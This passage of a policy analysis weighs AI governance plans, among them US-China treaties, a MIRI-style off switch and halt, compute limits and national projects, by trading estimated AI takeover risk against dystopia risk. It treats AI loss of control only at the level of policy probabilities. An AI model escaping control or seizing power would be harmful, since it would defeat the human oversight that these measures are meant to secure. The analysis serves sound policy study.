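These differences could change the decision. On Kokotajlo's figures, replacing Plan D with Plan A would reduce takeover risk by at least 60 points, enough at *w* = 3 to justify a 20-point rise in the risk of dystopia. On Greenblatt's figure for Plan D, the reduction would be between 15 and 26 points, enough to justify a rise of only 5 to 9 points. Greenblatt puts takeover risk under Plan C at 20 per cent, which is about as low as anyone's figure for Plan A. The comparison is loose because the estimates come from different parts of the project's work. But someone who accepted his estimate for Plan C would need a reason other than takeover risk to prefer a treaty, such as avoiding war or dictatorship.

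Domestic regulation could also spread power. In August 2026, according to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project suggested making companies devote perhaps 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies spend around half of their compute on AI research and development, and that cutting this to about 10 per cent would slow the race significantly. Customers would get more computing power, and the companies would have less for research that only they could use. Auditors would have to see how a company used its chips, but would not need to read customers' conversations.

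All of Lifland's outcome estimates assume that governments attempt the plan. Plan A puts its own chance of happening at only 3 to 15 per cent, against 25 to 50 per cent for Plan D. Anyone campaigning for a plan should therefore consider what a botched version would do. Greenblatt, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Plan A would hold up reasonably well because verification and strong transparency would achieve much of the benefit by themselves. Plan A describes a botched Plan B as more worrying, since a government could adopt the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

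### MIRI's comparison

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four broad paths. Their favourite is an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI worldwide, followed by a halt. A light-touch path would resemble today's. They rated each path as follows:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
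| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

A halt is at least as good as every alternative in every column. If the ratings were exact, no choice of *w* could make another path better. But Barnett and Scher give no probabilities, and "mid" could cover a wide range. If it ran from 5 to 20 per cent, a halt could carry 15 points more risk of lock-in than the light-touch path and still get the same rating. At *w* = 3, those 15 points would count as much as 45 points of extinction risk. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which advocates a halt, but even they rate a halt's risk of lock-in no lower than that of the light-touch path.

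The proposal is for governments to build the off switch even if they aren't yet willing to use it. The switch could be abused as soon as it existed, but it would reduce takeover risk only if governments used it in time. If they had a 40 per cent chance of doing so, and using it would remove 15 points of takeover risk, the expected benefit would be 6 points. The switch could then add at most 6 points of dystopia risk at *w* = 1, or 2 at *w* = 3, before it did more harm than good. This favours preparations that are hard to abuse, such as developing verification methods, over installing a remote halt early.

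*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* interprets the MIRI comparison as showing that a halt depends on the fewest conditions. By contrast, Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for a national project, including keeping its lead, avoiding war and preventing an authoritarian power grab. If the project had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each challenge, its chance of meeting all seven would be only 21 per cent (0.8<sup>7</sup>). But a plan with few conditions can still be unlikely to succeed if one of them is very hard to meet. A lasting agreement between the United States and China, for example, might be less likely than 21 per cent.

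### What changes the ranking

The same formula can rank several measures at once. All the risks in this table are invented, and the last two columns give *p* + *w* × *d*, so lower is better:

| Measure | Extinction or takeover | Dystopia | Harm at *w* = 1 | Harm at *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new restrictions | 25% | 10% | 35 | 55 |
| Licences and speed limits for developers | 18% | 9% | 27 | 45 |
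| Plan A with its safeguards | 10% | 8% | 18 | 34 |
| Plan A without its safeguards | 10% | 20% | 30 | 70 |
| Near-total halt | 7% | 15% | 22 | 52 |

Plan A is the best option in this comparison if its safeguards last. Without them, it is slightly better than doing nothing at *w* = 1 and much worse at *w* = 3. Plan A beats rules on developers if the safeguards have more than a 25 per cent chance of lasting at *w* = 1, or more than about 70 per cent at *w* = 3. People who fear dystopia most therefore have good reason to insist on the safeguards before they support the treaty.

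Rules on developers look worse if Chinese companies catch up. If the rules reduced takeover risk only to 23 per cent, their total at *w* = 1 would be 32, which is worse than Plan A without its safeguards. At *w* = 3 their total would be 50, still much better than that version of Plan A.

Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon will have a much smaller *p*<sub>0</sub>. If *p*<sub>0</sub> were 3 per cent and a measure removed two-thirds of it, a 0.7-point rise in dystopia risk would cancel the benefit at *w* = 3. thezvi, who takes Plan A seriously, agrees that people with this view should oppose the plan.

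An unstable agreement also justifies a smaller rise in dystopia risk. The AI Futures Project gives about even odds that its deal will dissolve or weaken significantly before 2040. In the original worked case, if the measure failed half the time and the risk of takeover then returned to 25 per cent, *p*<sub>1</sub> would average 17.5 per cent. The acceptable rise in dystopia risk would halve, to 7.5 points at *w* = 1 and 2.5 at *w* = 3. These limits would be too optimistic if the collapse left the world with more chips and a faster race.

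The choice between Plan A and a near-total halt depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how long a deal would last. If Soares is right that people working with AI systems would reach the wrong answers, Plan A's *p*<sub>1</sub> is much higher than 10 per cent and the halt could be better. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote in the discussion of its announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

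A commenter there proposed another version, restricting the supply of chips heavily while letting algorithms keep improving. The commenter thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The world would have fewer spare chips if the deal collapsed, but a 1 per cent yearly risk of permanent capture would add up to between 14 and 26 per cent over those years.

### The measures side by side

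In the table below, E marks evidence (a law in force or something that has already happened), A marks an argument from how the measure is designed or would probably work, and G marks a guess about the future.

| Measure | How much it slows AI | Who gains power | Whom it watches | How reversible it is | What must go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Restrict China's access to chips, with leaks; no limit on American companies (E) | Washington and the leading American companies (A) | Exporters, foreign data centres and large foreign customers (E) | Washington can relax them, as it did in January 2026 (E) | The leader uses its advantage to be careful (G) |
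| Plan A | Superintelligence arrives about ten years later (G) | The US and Chinese governments, and smaller AI companies (A) | Chipmakers, data centres and developers; users too if officials can read the traffic (A) | Either country can leave, but both may lose their new data centres (A) | The deal and its safeguards last (G) |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Stops nearly all progress, perhaps for decades (A) | A council of the United States and China (A) | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and AI researchers (A) | Training can resume, but only once the council is satisfied (A) | Both countries keep the ban until alignment research succeeds (G) |
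| Limits on chip supply alone | 15 to 30 years (G) | Whoever allocates the chips (A) | Chip factories and buyers (A) | Factories can increase production later (A) | Better algorithms don't make up for the missing chips (G) |
| Disclosure laws | Hardly at all by themselves (A) | Officials gain a little (A) | Large developers (E) | Legislatures can repeal them (A) | Someone acts on what companies reveal (G) |
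| Licences and speed limits for developers | Anything from slightly to severely (A) | The regulator, and large companies if they capture it (A) | Developers' models and internal research (A) | Officials can approve a model they once refused (A) | Officials treat companies equally, and China doesn't overtake them (G) |
| Voluntary pauses and outside evaluators | Weeks so far (E) | The companies that choose when to stop (A) | Work inside a few companies (E) | Companies can resume when they like (E) | Competitors also hold back (G) |
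| Open models and stronger defences | Not at all, and may speed it up (A) | Outside researchers and small companies, but also attackers (A) | Few people, mainly buyers of DNA and dangerous materials (A) | Nobody can recall released weights (A) | Defences keep pace with attacks (G) |
| A US national project | Could pause more easily, or could race China (A) | The president (A) | Project staff and owners of many chips (A) | Hard to undo once competitors have gone (A) | The project controls its AI and nobody uses it for a coup (G) |
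| An exclusive international laboratory | Could pause for months (A) | The founders, especially the United States (A) | Large training runs, and chip buyers in other countries (A) | Hard to undo once it has a monopoly (A) | Washington obeys the voting rules (G) |
| A partnership of middle-sized powers | Not at all, because it adds a competitor (A) | Governments other than Washington and Beijing (A) | Mainly its own staff (A) | Members could withdraw (G) | Its models get close to the best (G) |
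| Threats of sabotage | Unclear, and possibly only through real attacks (G) | Armed forces and intelligence services (A) | Rival AI projects (A) | Governments can withdraw a threat but can't undo a war (A) | Spies can tell dangerous projects from harmless ones (G) |
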